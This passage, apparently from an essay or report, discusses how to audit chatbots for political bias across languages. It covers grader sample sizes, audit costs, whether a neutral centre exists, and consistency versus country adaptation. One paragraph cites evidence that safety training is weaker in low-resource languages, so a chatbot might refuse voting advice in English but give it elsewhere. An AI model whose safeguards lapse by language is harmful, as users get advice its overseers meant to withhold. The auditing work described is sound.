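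The human work costs far more. The auditor needs 1,080 short translations (60 statements × 3 forms × 6 translations). If the models answer in free text, people also have to check the grader. Suppose that the grader mislabels about 10 per cent of texts, and the auditor wants to know the difference between its error rates in two languages to within 5 percentage points. The number of texts needed on each political side in each language is

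n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 277

Covering two sides in four languages brings the total to 2,216 texts. If two people each spend two minutes reading every text, they will need about 148 hours between them.

This is a reasonable amount of work for a large developer, but a lot for a university group or a small regulator. An auditor with less money could first ask models to choose from fixed answers, which is a less sensitive test but needs no grader, and then ask for free-text answers only in the languages where gaps appear.

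Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could easily translate them. A Swedish translation would be useful, but it would still test how a chatbot handles American politics. Testing it on Swedish politics would require new pairs of prompts, and someone would have to decide which two of the eight parties in Sweden's parliament to set against each other.

### Is there a centre to measure from?

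A more basic objection is that no position is neutral in every country. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the American ones partly because Sweden is generally further left, with higher taxes and a larger welfare state. The same answer about public healthcare could be near the middle in Sweden and on the left in the United States.

This is a serious problem for any claim that a chatbot is neutral everywhere. It matters less for measuring language dependence, because a gap between two languages does not depend on where the centre lies. Comparing paired requests also needs no centre, because it tests whether both sides get equally good help. But someone still has to choose the sides, and the Dutch results show how this can affect parties that belong to neither.

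### Should the answers be the same in every language?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues make the best case for consistency. A company serves speakers of English, Spanish and French under one brand, but most users never see what it tells people in the other languages, so they cannot complain about a difference or switch to a competitor because of it. In a country with more than one language, the difference also divides citizens who vote in the same elections. A Catalan speaker and a Spanish speaker in Barcelona should not get different accounts of the independence dispute just because they typed in different languages.

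Consistency across languages also offers some protection from state influence where a government controls much of the text in a language. A chatbot that adapted to the views most common in Chinese or Russian text would partly be adapting to state media.

Identical answers across languages can be wrong or useless. A Swedish voter who asks about taxes needs an answer about Swedish parties and Swedish law. A question that the main parties in one country regard as settled may divide voters in another, where a fair answer may need to explain the disagreement at greater length. Consistency could also spread one country's idea of balance to others. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English shifted answers in four other languages, so a developer who tuned a chatbot to the American centre might move its French and Italian answers too. Those answers would then match the English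 ones, but French and Italian users would have no particular reason to find them balanced.

However, the argument for adaptation is mostly about countries, and the prompt language is a poor guide to a user's country. Someone writing in Turkish may vote in Germany. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the facts and the treatment of each side the same across languages, while matching the parties, laws and examples to the country the user is asking about.

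Chatbots could follow a simple rule of refusing to give voting advice everywhere, as the Dutch authority wants. That rule would still need testing in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite earlier evidence that safety training is weaker in languages with less data, so a chatbot might reliably refuse in English but give advice in one of those languages.

An audit can separate the two kinds of difference by naming the country in the prompt. For example, it could ask a chatbot about a Swiss referendum in German, French and Italian, each time as a user who says they vote in Zurich. The user's location stays the same, so it gives the chatbot no reason to change its answer. If the answers still differ by more than they do when the question is repeated in one language, adaptation to the user's country cannot justify the difference.
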